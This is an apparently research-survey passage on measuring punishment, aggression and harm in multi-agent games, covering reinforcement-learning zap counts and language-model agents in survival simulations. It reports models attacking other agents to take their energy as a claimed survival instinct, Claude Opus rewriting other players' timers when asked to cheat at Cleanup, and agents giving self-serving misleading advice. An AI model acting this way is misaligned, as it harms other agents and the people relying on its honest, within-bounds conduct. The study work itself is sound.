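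The envy term can make it worthwhile for an agent to fine another player. Suppose that four of the five players have two apples each and the fifth has eight. With $\alpha = 5$ and no guilt term, each of the four has a utility of $2 - \frac{5}{4} \times 6 = -5.5$. If one of them fines the leader, it loses one point and the leader falls far below zero. The agent is then one point behind each of the other three, and its utility rises to $1 - \frac{5}{4} \times 3 = -2.75$. With these numbers, a fine is worthwhile only against a player who is more than 3.8 apples ahead.

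Players in a grid world earn rewards at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which rewards count for less over time. Every agent could see every other agent's total.

In Harvest, where the beam fines its victim, envy helped the group earn more total reward, eat more apples and make the apples last longer, even when only one agent in five was envious. The researchers attribute this to punishment, in which the envious agent fines players who over-pick and those players learn to stop.

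Some of the evidence supports that explanation. Fined players keep picking, so the gain can't have come from having fewer pickers. When the researchers delayed the envy signal so that it no longer coincided with the over-picking, effective policing did not arise. Envy also failed to help in Cleanup, where the group needs someone to clean, because a fine that discourages over-picking doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive.

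The paper's supplement gives two reasons why over-pickers might receive more of the fines: staying out of the policing agent's way may itself amount to restraint, and policing agents may avoid shooting one another for fear of retaliation. The argument then relies on "assuming that defectors are especially targeted". The paper doesn't report who fined whom or give a count of fines by target that would test this assumption.

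The claim that envious agents zap players for over-picking needs testing, because the envy formula penalizes an agent only for being behind. Another player can be ahead because it stripped a patch or because it found a good one and tended it, and an envious agent has the same reason to zap either player. In Harvest, over-picking brings immediate reward, so the players who are ahead at any moment may well be the ones who have just over-picked, but a researcher would have to check that this happens in the game.

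Later results with agents of this kind are mixed. The envious agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained did badly, as described earlier. In *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Alamiyan-Harandi, Hassanjani and Ramazi (2023) trained four agents in Harvest with weak inequity aversion, and the group averaged 495 points, against 622 without it. (They call these agents averse to earning more than others, but in their printed formula the coefficient they switched on penalizes earning less.) The settings differ a good deal, so neither result contradicts the one-in-five finding, but giving agents this trait clearly isn't enough to make their beams useful.

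### Hitting marked players

Harvest has no explicit rule against over-picking, so it is hard to tell which hits were punishment for it. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) built a rule into their game in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, so they could count hits on players who had broken it separately from hits on those who had not.

Eight agents at a time forage for 24 kinds of berry, each a different colour and worth 4 points. One kind is poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats the berry, and from then on the agent gets only 1 point per berry. This delay makes it very hard for the agent to learn which berry was to blame. In one version of the game, eating the poisonous berry is taboo, and an agent that does so is marked with a different colour that only the other agents can see. The mark stays until one of them hits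 the agent with a zap.

The mark changes what a hit pays.

| Player hit | Shooter | Victim | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

An agent that couldn't tell marked players from unmarked ones would gain reward overall from its hits only if more than 57% of the players it hit were marked. Agents therefore have good reason to learn to target marked players.

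Berries are plentiful in this game, so agents gain little by getting a rival out of the way, which is probably the motive for most of the firing in Gathering. But they have another motive to fire, because they receive a bounty for each hit on a marked player. Köster and colleagues use the bounty to represent whatever rewards people get from punishing, and they don't claim to show where such a motive or the rule itself comes from.

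During training, hits on unmarked players fell quickly. Hits on marked players rose steeply at first as agents got better at catching them, then fell as agents ate fewer taboo berries, which left fewer rule-breakers to hit. A low count of hits on marked players could therefore come from an untrained group that can't enforce the rule or from a trained one that hardly needs to. Without the rule, agents never learned to avoid the poison.

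A total that combines hits on rule-breakers with hits on other agents could stay level even if agents went from shooting at everyone to shooting only at rule-breakers.

The researchers also added a second taboo, against a harmless berry. Agents at first ate more forbidden berries and received more punishment, but violations and punishment then declined faster than with one taboo and ended up lower. Some groups with only the useful taboo went back to hitting unmarked players, while groups with two taboos did not. The later journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), attributes this to practice. Catching a marked player takes the same skill whichever rule the player broke, so a pointless rule gives agents more chances to learn it.

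### Learning a rule from other agents' zaps

The experimenters decide what is forbidden in Köster's game, but in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents learn this from which players the others zap. One of the paper's two games is Allelopathic Harvest, where the group does best by planting berries of a single colour. A player takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so a grey player usually lives off other players' work.

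Unlike the mark in Köster's game, a player's mark in this game shows only that someone has hit that player. The player's colour shows what the player has been doing.

Vinitsky and colleagues record a sanctioning opportunity whenever one agent is able to fire and another is within range. A zap on the next step counts as disapproval, and no zap counts as approval. All agents receive the full list of opportunities, including what the first agent saw and did in each. Each agent uses the list to train a classifier, a network that predicts from a picture whether the group would disapprove. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent then gets a bonus of 0.2 for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval and a penalty of 0.4 for zapping when it doesn't, both smaller than the reward for a berry.

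Agents with the classifier settled on a single colour more often and earned more reward, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. The researchers found that this gain did not come from less zapping. With the classifier, the number of zaps per episode stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in the other game, a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. They describe these zaps as punishment events, which suggests they counted hits. They conclude that the agents must have been using the beam differently.

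The researchers estimated the chance of being zapped for players of each colour in Allelopathic Harvest. They compared both grey players and players of the second most common colour with players of the dominant colour. The classifier strengthened the pressure against deviating from the dominant colour, although the number of zaps did not differ between the two kinds of group.

### Who gets hit, per chance to hit them

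The same idea works in any game with a rule that a researcher can write down. Let $O_1$ be the number of steps on which an agent could fire and had within range a player who had just broken the rule, and $H_1$ the number of times it hit such a player. Let $O_0$ and $H_0$ be the same numbers for players who had not. The conditional zap rates and their ratio are

$$z_1 = \frac{H_1}{O_1}, \qquad z_0 = \frac{H_0}{O_0}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{z_1}{z_0}.$$

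A ratio of 1 means that breaking the rule makes no difference to the agent's hits. Vinitsky and colleagues plotted the logarithm of this kind of ratio for their colours.

Here are three invented agents, each with 40 hits.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with a rule-breaker in range | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Hits on rule-breakers | 30 | 8 | 32 |
| Steps with a rule-keeper in range | 400 | 400 | 100 |
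| Hits on rule-keepers | 10 | 32 | 8 |
| Rate against rule-breakers | 30% | 8% | 8% |
| Rate against rule-keepers | 2.5% | 8% | 8% |
| Ratio | 12 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio separates agents A and B, which a count can't do. Agent A is twelve times as likely to hit a player who has broken the rule as one who hasn't, while agent B hits everyone at the same rate. A simpler measure, the share of hits that land on rule-breakers, can mislead. Agent C's share is 80%, higher than agent A's 75%, but only because most of the players around agent C are breaking the rule.

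To classify a zap as punishment, the researcher has to define the rule and decide how recently the target must have broken it. One definition is already available for Harvest. Hughes and colleagues built restrained agents for a comparison by blocking them from picking apples in areas where few were left. Any player who picks in such an area could count as an over-picker for, say, the next 25 steps.

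It's better to report both rates along with their ratio. Rates of 0.12% and 0.01% also have a ratio of 12, but a player would hardly notice the difference. Deterrence depends on the difference between the rates, as in the inequality at the start of this section, and agent A's difference of 27.5 percentage points per step is very large.

When a group enforces its rule well, players soon stop breaking it and $O_1$ falls towards zero, which is a problem for the measure. Vinitsky and colleagues had a similar problem. When they let the classifiers keep learning throughout training, the group's return rose early and then fell back. One explanation they suggest is that the classifiers forgot how to treat behaviour that no longer occurred. A researcher can avoid the problem by adding a player programmed to break the rule and observing what the trained agents do to it.

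### What a high ratio leaves open

An agent may zap over-pickers because of where they stand. A player that has just stripped a patch is likely to be near apples, as are the rivals an agent would selfishly want out of the way. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may at first have learned something as simple as "zap an agent if it might compete with you over a visible berry".

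Suppose that an agent ignores the rule entirely. It hits players who are next to apples on 20% of the steps when they are in range, and all others on 2%. Over-pickers are next to apples 90% of the time and restrained players 30% of the time. The agent's rates are then

$$z_1 = 0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 2\% = 18.2\%, \qquad z_0 = 0.3 \times 20\% + 0.7 \times 2\% = 7.4\%,$$

and the ratio is about 2.5. If the researcher compares only the steps on which the target was next to an apple, both rates are 20% and the ratio drops to 1. In games where players carry a visible sign of what they have done, there is a stronger test, which is to give the sign to a player at random and see whether the hits follow it.

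A high ratio can also mean that agents are enforcing a bad rule. An agent that punished every player who ate Köster's harmless berry, and nobody else, would score as a perfect enforcer. In Allelopathic Harvest, half the players prefer red berries and half prefer green, yet some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred. Agents in those groups could be reliably punishing one another for planting red or green, even though either would be better.

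Punishment still takes points from the players who are hit. If agents A and B played Köster's game, the players hit by each agent would lose 1,400 points in total. Although both agents make the same number of hits, the whole group would lose 1,150 points to agent A's hits and 1,920 to agent B's, because a hit on a rule-keeper earns the shooter no bounty. The group gains overall from agent A's hits only if the restraint they enforce is worth more than 1,150 points.

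## Attack counts of language-model agents under scarcity

Since 2025, researchers have also counted attacks by language models playing in simulated worlds. At each step, the model receives a written description of its surroundings and available actions, then writes its choice. It gets no training in the game. An agent in Gathering fires because firing led to more reward in earlier episodes, but a language model may attack in its first game because of its prompt and what it learned from its training text.

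The prompt usually explains what an attack does, so attack counts for language-model agents avoid one objection to beam counts in Gathering, where agents start without knowing that the beam removes other players. But the number of attacks can then depend on how the experimenter worded the prompt.

### Two agents with nothing to eat

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid with no goal in their prompt. An agent uses one unit of energy per step when it stands still and two when it moves, and it gains 50 when it reaches a food source. Agents that run out of energy die. They can also send messages, share energy, reproduce, or attack another agent and take its energy.

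In a test of extreme scarcity, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food on the map. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models, including both Claude models, never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of its trials.

An agent that stands still can live for about 20 steps, or about 40 if it immediately kills the other agent and takes all its energy. An attack therefore transfers up to 20 steps of life from the victim to the attacker, but it can't save the attacker, because no food will ever appear. The agents couldn't know this, since they saw only a five-by-five area around themselves, and in many trials they searched for food together until both died.

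The number of attacks may differ from the number of deaths. The prompt describes attacking as killing, but each agent's status report has a line listing who has attacked it. One GPT-style justification in the paper gives an earlier attack by the other agent as a reason for striking back, so either some victims survived or that agent was mistaken.

Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran, but it was almost certainly six per model and prompt. Every percentage in their results is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations are also consistent with six trials. In one condition, for example, GPT-4.1-mini shared energy 2.83 times per trial on average, with a standard deviation of 6.94. Six trials would produce these figures if the agents shared 17 times in one trial and never in the other five.

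GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and each Gemini model attacked in three. With so few trials, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's attack rate runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. The zero counts are also uncertain, because a model that attacks in 30% of trials in the long run has about a 12% chance of not attacking in any of six trials.

Masumori and Ikegami claim more in their abstract than their results support. They write that attack rates reached over 80% "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o passed 80%. It is hard to call GPT-4o the strongest of a group that included the newer GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, neither of which attacked. The researchers also conclude that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4o did attack more than GPT-4o-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pasichnyk (2026) went further in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI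 Agents*, citing the study as finding rates above 80% in both GPT-4o and Gemini.

The researchers ran the two-agent trial only without food, so it also can't show that scarcity caused the attacks. They ran a larger simulation with food, in which GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally, but it had many more agents and lasted 1,000 steps. To test for an effect like the one in Gathering, they would have to repeat the two-agent trial with different amounts of food.

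### Fewer attacks because fewer agents are alive

Pasichnyk varied scarcity in a game called the Survival Arena, in which 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a nine-by-nine grid for up to 60 turns. Each agent uses up a fixed amount of food every turn and dies if it has none left. Eight places on the map each produce three units of food per turn. An attack costs one token, a second currency in the game, and injures another agent in the same cell.

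In the main set of runs, only the food cost changed.

| Food cost per turn | Attacks | All actions | Attacks as a share of actions | Turns played | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 | 648 | 11.7% | 60 | 3 |
| 2 (second run) | 85 | about 740 | 11.5% | 60 | 4 |
| 4 | 63 | 537 | 11.7% | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 61 | 419 | 14.6% | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 39 | 308 | 12.7% | 58 | 1 |
| 7 | 19 | 201 | 9.5% | 20 | 1 |

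(The total for the second run is worked back from its attack share.)

Between the first row and the last, the attack count fell by three quarters, mostly because the agents took fewer actions. The share of actions that were attacks fell by only about a fifth. At the first run's rate, the agents in the last run would have made about 24 attacks, so some 52 of the drop of 57 attacks are due to the smaller number of actions and only about five to the lower rate. These totals support Pasichnyk's explanation that agents died before they could fight. Someone who saw only the attack counts would conclude that hunger made these agents more peaceful, the reverse of the 2017 result.

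Even that small difference in rates could easily be chance. The share peaks at a food cost of 5, but that peak could also be chance.

Attacks as a share of all actions are still an imperfect measure, because an agent can attack only when another agent is in its cell. The run with the greatest scarcity also ended after 20 turns, so its share covers only the opening of a game, while the other runs include long stretches with few agents left. A fairer comparison would take the attacks in the first 20 turns of each run and divide them by the number of turns agents spent with a possible target.

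Food was also scarce in all of these runs. The map produces at most 24 units per turn, enough for 12 agents if each needs 2 units and only three if each needs 7, and the game starts with 16 agents. The comparison with plentiful food comes from Pasichnyk's earlier runs with a previous version of the game. With the same number of food sources, agents made 6 attacks when they needed no food, 16 when each needed 1 unit per turn, and 22 when each needed 2. All three games lasted 60 turns and ended with seven or eight survivors, so differences in deaths probably don't explain the rise. The rise looks like the pattern in Gathering.

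But three runs are too few to support a conclusion, because attack counts vary so much between runs. Pasichnyk's first two test runs had the same listed food cost and number of food sources, yet one produced 58 attacks in 50 turns and the other 10 in 60. The study is a preprint that uses a single, older model, with only one run for most settings. Pasichnyk acknowledges these limits and notes that they rule out significance tests.

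The paper's claim that competition for mates eliminates aggression rests on one 40-turn game with no attacks. In that game, agents could also reproduce and send messages, and the grid was smaller. Any of these changes might have reduced the attacks, or the run might have had none by chance.

The two studies' percentages also have different denominators, since Masumori and Ikegami report the share of trials with an attack, while the Survival Arena figures are the share of actions that are attacks. An agent that attacks on 11.7% of its actions, independently each time, has a 92% chance of attacking at least once in 20 actions. An agent with a rate of 11.7% in Survival Arena could therefore be more aggressive than one with a rate of 83.3% in Masumori and Ikegami's study.

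### Results from other simulations

Other simulations with language models don't show a consistent effect of scarcity. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents had an aggression score of 0.093 when food was abundant, higher than under the other resource conditions, and moderate scarcity promoted coordination. The highest score in any condition was 0.12, when agents couldn't perceive the artifacts already in their world. What agents can perceive may therefore affect aggression at least as much as the food supply does.

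*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports a larger effect of information. In its sustainability game, attacks almost tripled when agents could see how many resources their neighbours held. The number of runs that ended in coexistence also roughly doubled, while average survival stayed at 0.55. Without the information, attacks were rare, but 39 of 48 runs ended in near-universal extinction.

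The simulations also lasted longer when agents could see their neighbours' stocks. If the tripling refers to total attacks, part of it may be because agents lived longer and had more time to attack, which is the reverse of the problem in Survival Arena.

An attack count can also miss competition. In *The Energy Society* (2026), every word an agent generates uses up a limited budget, and an agent that exhausts its budget stops operating. When the agents competed, they sometimes made self-serving recommendations. Misleading advice could harm another agent as much as an attack, but an attack count would not include it.

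### Models that write the players' code

A language model can also write a program that plays the game in its place. In *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs for ten-player Gathering, with all ten players running the same program. The model was instructed to maximize the average reward per player and revised its program three times using feedback from the results. In one condition the feedback was only that reward, and in the other it also included measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

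In the examples Gallego prints, a program written with only the reward as feedback gave each player a strip of the map but also contained routines for shooting rivals and chasing those it had already hit once. A program written with the extra measures assigned each apple to the nearest player and never fired.

Gallego describes the combat as wasteful, but the average rewards hardly differ.

| Apples collected per step, all ten players | Reward only | Reward and social measures |
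|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 |

The map can supply only about 4.8 apples per step, and Gemini's programs came close to that limit under both kinds of feedback. Claude's results with the social measures ranged from 1.60 to 4.58, so their average advantage of 0.06 is meaningless.

These rewards don't show how much fighting took place. Finding a combat routine in a program's code doesn't show this either, because the conditions for running it may never be met. Gallego showed the models the peace metric, which would have helped here, but gives no values for it in the results or the appendix.

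The absence of shooting is also weak evidence of how a model would treat a rival. One program controls all the players and the target is their average reward, so any apple a player gains by tagging another is one that a copy of itself loses. Gallego (2026) acknowledges in a follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, that using one shared program replaces the social dilemma with a coordination problem.

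The prompts also discouraged firing. In the first study, the prompt included a sample program with the comment "never beam". In the follow-up, a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote the instructions for the model writing the programs, and its version for Gathering emphasized that players running the same code should never use the beam. The resulting programs collected about 2.5 apples per step with four players. There are again no peace values. Even a beam count of zero would mainly show that the model had followed instructions.

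Programs can also remove players without firing. In a separate experiment, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of cheating at Cleanup. One of its programs changed the removal timers of the other nine players so that those players never came back, and the cheating player's reward rose from 17 to 103 against simple opponents. The peace metric would reflect those absences, but a beam count would stay at zero.

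### How framing changes the count

Masumori and Ikegami repeated their two-agent trial after adding "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking. The paper's text describes the Gemini 2.5 Flash result in reverse.

In a separate experiment, the researchers ordered single agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a poisoned area and warned them that stepping into the area would soon kill them. The table gives all the percentages as numbers of trials out of six.

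| Model | Attacked, original prompt | Attacked, with the game sentence | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's drop in attacks points to a genuine survival instinct, because the model attacked less once it took the situation for a game. Attack counts can't separate this explanation from another that fits the drop equally well. The original prompt mentions energy, dying and killing, and a model trained on human writing may continue it as a survival story. The extra sentence may lead the model to continue it as a different kind of text.

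The poison results are awkward for the idea of a general survival instinct. If attacks came from a strong drive to stay alive, the models that attacked should also have refused to walk into poison. GPT-4o fits this, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials and obeyed the lethal order in all six. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the two smaller OpenAI models mostly refused the order and never attacked anyone. (GPT-4o-mini reached the treasure in only half of its trials even when the path was safe, so some of its refusals may have been failures to navigate.)

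With six trials per cell, the effect of the sentence is uncertain. If it made no difference to GPT-4o, a split at least as uneven as five against one would still occur about 8% of the time. Whether the drop was a real effect or luck, 83.3% is not a reliable general attack rate for GPT-4o, because it either depends on one particular prompt or comes from too few trials. The sentence also changes the ranking of the models, since GPT-4o attacks most often without it and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacks most often with it.

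Some changes of wording matter less. Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" in the prompt with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and reported similar behaviour, but gave no figures. The situation implied by the prompt may matter more than the name of the action. This is also relevant to the Survival Arena, where the prompt opens with a statement that the agent is "in a survival arena". Pasichnyk considers the prompt free of behavioural hints, but didn't test a more neutral opening.

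The goals in a prompt can also lead to attacks that the prompt doesn't request. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes agents with a "selfish" prompt that emphasizes their own survival and reproduction but doesn't call for aggression against other selfish agents. In one game with scarce resources, such an agent decided at step 2 that another selfish agent was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it without provocation. It kept attacking although the victim never fought back. At step 15, a group of agents with a "moral" prompt killed the attacker. The hostility came from the model's interpretation of a role that the experimenters had written.

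An attack share from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of a model's disposition. It can still show that a behaviour is possible, as when GPT-4o killed for energy without being told to. A claim about disposition would need many more trials, which should use several neutral descriptions of the same situation and report both the average result and the spread across descriptions. The trials would also need to use current models, since all eight in the two-agent trial date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

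Researchers could test the motive for attacks by telling the agents in the two-agent trial that killing another agent yields no energy. A model that attacked only to survive should then stop, while one that was playing out a violent story might continue.

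## Harm without zaps, and measuring the victim's loss directly

An agent can take more from the others by picking an apple than by firing at one of them. In the earlier example of a five-place patch with twelve players, the group loses 3.3 apples when a player takes one of the last three, and about 3.0 of that loss falls on the other eleven players. A player tagged for 25 steps loses 2.5 apples if it normally picks 0.1 per step. A beam count includes only the tag, even though picking the apple does more harm.

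### Stripping a shared orchard

*OpenSocialJax* tested eight language models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in teams of five copies of the same model. In its OpenHarvest game, apples differ in colour and ripeness, and agents have to work out what each kind is worth. As in the commons game, a patch picked bare doesn't regrow. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps on each of three maps, and no model kept the orchard alive for a full trial. Claude's orchards lasted much longer than the others, and its agents averaged 13.5 points each per trial, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other seven models.

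These agents could also zap one another. A hit sends the victim back to a starting point, where it can't act for 12 steps, and nobody gains or loses points. The paper gives no zap counts, so we can't tell how much of the low scores came from beams. But one prompt in the appendix, for a GPT-6-Sol agent at step 40 of its first trial, lists three hits on that agent, two by one rival and one by another.

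Three full absences would take 36 steps, but the same prompt shows the agent choosing an action on each of the previous 15 steps, which leaves at most 25 for absences. Either some of the absences overlapped or the log counts hits differently. Multiplying hits by removal time would overstate the lost time here.

How much a victim loses from those 12 steps also depends on when they fall. In a team of five different models, one Claude agent noted that its rivals had stripped every patch by about step 50 to 65. Twelve steps are about a fifth of that period. A victim hit after that loses very little, because hardly anything is left to pick.

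Claude's score in the mixed team fell to about the level of the other models, and its agents stopped leaving apples to regrow. One of them noted that it had zapped the worst over-picker once or twice without stopping it, which makes that agent the aggressor if aggression is measured by zaps alone.

### Leaving the cleaning to others

In OpenCleanup, the study's version of Cleanup, agents clean the river by firing a beam at the waste. The instructions mention no effect of the beam on other players, so a count of firings would mostly measure work for the group. In one trial of a GPT-6-Luna team, one agent ate 39 apples without firing, while a teammate cleared 49 cells of waste and ate none.

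The researchers measured how widely agents shared the cleaning with an effective number of cleaners,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the waste cleared. Five equal shares give 5. If one agent does 60% of the work and the other four do 10% each, the result is 2.5. The number fell over the trials for nearly every model, but that isn't always free-riding. Claude and Gemma 4 kept their total cleaning and their scores high, which looks more like a division of labour. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and two others cleaned less in later trials and earned less.

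In the mixed team, Claude's agent did a growing share of the cleaning and earned far less than it did among copies of itself, while the models that cleaned the least gained the most.

Whether the idle agents harmed the cleaner is debatable, because the size of its loss depends on the baseline. The cleaner lost a good deal relative to an equal split of the work, but relative to a trial in which the idle agents never moved, it lost only the apples they took that it would otherwise have collected.

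### Claiming, planting and blocking

In Territory, painting over a player's walls can do as much damage as hitting them with a beam. Suppose a player paints over ten of its neighbour's walls at step 200 of a 1,000-step episode. At 0.01 points per wall per step, the neighbour loses 80 points if it never reclaims the walls. If the walls were on the neighbour's side of the map but still unclaimed, the loss depends on when the neighbour would have painted them, if ever.

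In Allelopathic Harvest, planting more of one colour of berry slows the ripening of the other two. Agapiou and colleagues set each unripe berry's chance of ripening at 0.000005 per step for every plant of its colour on the map, which starts with 116 plants of each of the three colours. Whether replanting harms a player can depend on how far it goes. If players who prefer red replant half of the green plants as red, the map produces about 17% more berries, but players who prefer green earn about 6% less, because they get two points for a green berry and one for any other. If the replanting continues until every plant is red, those same players earn 2.25 times what they earned at the start. These figures assume that players pick berries as soon as they ripen and share each colour equally. Players also plant with a beam, so a log that didn't distinguish the planting beam from the zapping beam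 would be useless as a record of attacks.

An agent can also harm others by getting in their way. In one test of Collaborative Cooking, a game where players prepare food together, an agent that acted at random scored better than any trained agent. Agapiou and colleagues explain that it stayed out of the way of its competent partners, while the trained agents interfered with them. On a map with one-cell doorways, an agent could shut a rival out of a room full of apples by standing still in a doorway.

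Agents may also keep rivals away with a beam they hardly ever fire, as with the guarded doorways in the commons game. A rival that has learned to avoid a patch where it would have picked 20 apples loses all 20, even if the beam count for the episode is zero. This follows from how these agents learn and isn't an experimental finding, but it would be worth testing.

### Comparing the other players' returns

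One way to include all of these harms is to measure how well the other players do, regardless of which acts affected them. Each test in Melting Pot mixes trained agents with a background population, a set of players they did not encounter in training. The main score is the trained agents' average return. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the background players' average return, to see whether the trained agents lower it, and the inequality among the background players, to see whether the harm falls on only a few.

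This comparison is easy to make and would pick up stripping, blocking and deterrence as readily as zaps. But the background players' baseline return would probably depend on whether the newcomers' places were left empty, filled with agents that act at random, or filled with more players from the background population. The measure also gives only one total per episode, so it can't show which act did the damage.

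### Replaying a single act

To find the cost of one hit, a researcher can save the complete state of the game just before the agent fires, then run the rest of the episode twice. In one branch the agent fires, and in the other it stands still for that step. The difference in the victim's reward is the loss:

$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[G^{(k)}(\text{stand still}) - G^{(k)}(\text{fire})\right]$$

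Here $G$ is the victim's total undiscounted reward from that step to the end of the episode, and $n$ is the number of pairs of runs. A single pair with the original random numbers gives the loss in that episode, while many pairs with fresh random numbers give the expected loss from such a hit.

The same subtraction works for other acts, such as picking the last apple in a patch or painting a neighbour's wall. It fails for an agent blocking a doorway, because that agent is already standing still, so both branches are identical. In that case, the alternative action has to be stepping aside.

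Starting both branches from the same random seed isn't quite enough to keep them comparable, because many games draw all their random numbers from a single sequence. If a removed player uses none while it is out, the branches soon use different numbers for the same apple, which may then grow in one branch but not the other for reasons unrelated to the hit. Giving each player and each apple location its own sequence avoids this.

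*ReplayRCA* (2026) applies a similar method to failures of AI agents that use software tools. Before changing anything, it repeats every recorded action and checks that every observation matches the recording. It then replaces one action, runs several continuations, and subtracts the result of a "paired placebo", in which the agent's original action goes through the same restoring and restarting. Both terms in the formula above should also come from fresh runs. If one came from the original recording, any effect of the restart would count as part of the harm.

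Some researchers predict the two branches instead of running them. *MAGIC* (2026), a training method for cooperating agents, compares branches that differ only in one agent's action, using a learned model of the game to predict what follows. This could help when nobody can restore the real game, although any error in the model becomes an error in the estimate. *MAGIC* also measures how much an action changes the futures of the agent's teammates, rather than whether it leaves them worse off.

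### Two published definitions of harm

The replay formula is close to a definition from Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*. They compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action, and count only the cases in which the person would have been better off:

$$h = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\ U^{*} - U\}\right]$$

$U$ is the person's actual utility and $U^{*}$ is their utility under the default action. The average is over whatever remains uncertain about the alternative, given what happened. Computing it usually requires a causal model, but Richens and colleagues point out that in a simulation the random factors are known, so the alternative can be measured directly.

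The maximum in the formula stops harms and benefits from cancelling out. Suppose a victim loses ten apples from a hit in half of the replays and gains two in the other half, where it happens to restart beside a full patch. The average loss is four, but the expected harm is five and the expected benefit is one. Reporting only the average would hide that some of these hits helped the victim.

The main objection is that the replay can miss a harm when someone else would have done the same thing. Agent A tags a player, who misses five apples as a result. If A had stood still, agent B would have tagged that player a step later, so the replay gives A a loss of about zero even though A's hit removed the player. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) treats this kind of case as a reason to reject any definition that only asks what would have happened otherwise. Richens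 and colleagues reply that one can measure the direct harm by making B do in the alternative branch exactly what it did in the original, which gives a loss of five. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to hold fixed gives the researcher too much freedom to tailor the result.

Their own definition uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and some alternative would have caused a better one, where a researcher may hold other events fixed as they actually happened. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn this into an amount:

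$$\max\{0,\ \min(d, u') - u\}$$

where $u$ is the actual utility, $u'$ is the utility under an alternative, and $d$ is the default. They take whichever alternative gives the largest result.

The default level $d$ helps separate harming someone from failing to help. Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping golf clubs he might have given him, because Robin had no reason to expect them. In OpenCleanup, the idle agents harmed the cleaner if $d$ is what a player earns when everyone cleans, but perhaps not if $d$ is what a player earns among idlers. The disagreement is therefore about which default to use, and it remains unsettled.

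Richens and colleagues object that, under this definition, nobody who stays above the default can be harmed. If $d$ is 30 apples, an agent could fire at a rival until the rival's harvest fell from 100 to 60, and the measured harm would be zero. They also object to taking the largest result, because that compares every act with the best one available to the agent. In a game with eight actions, a shooter would be blamed for not making the one move that would have helped its victim most.

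The two definitions can give different numbers. *Counterfactual harm* and *Quantifying Harm* both discuss a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Taking no treatment as the default action, Richens and colleagues find that the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients, the ones who would have lived without it. Beckers and colleagues get 16% for the first treatment, counting patients who die after it but would have survived the second, and 20% for the second.

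For beams, a named default action seems the more practical choice because it needs only one kind of replay and lets readers see what the comparison was, which they need to know.

### How the baseline decides the answer

Suppose rivals hit a player five times in an episode, and the player finishes with 30 apples. Without any single one of those hits, it would have finished with 34. If no agent had ever had a beam, the agents would have overpicked the field until it collapsed, as in the 2017 commons game, and the player would have finished with 22.

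| Course of events | Apples | Loss from what actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 30 | – |
| The shooter stands still instead of making one hit | 34 | 4 |
| No beams, and the field collapses | 22 | −8 |

The player lost four apples from the hit but gained eight from the practice of tagging. Either figure could support a paper's claim about whether tagging is harmful. The loss is the relevant figure for deciding whether to penalise the shooter, because the shooter could have held its fire that once without causing the apple field to collapse. The gain matters when deciding whether the game should have beams at all.

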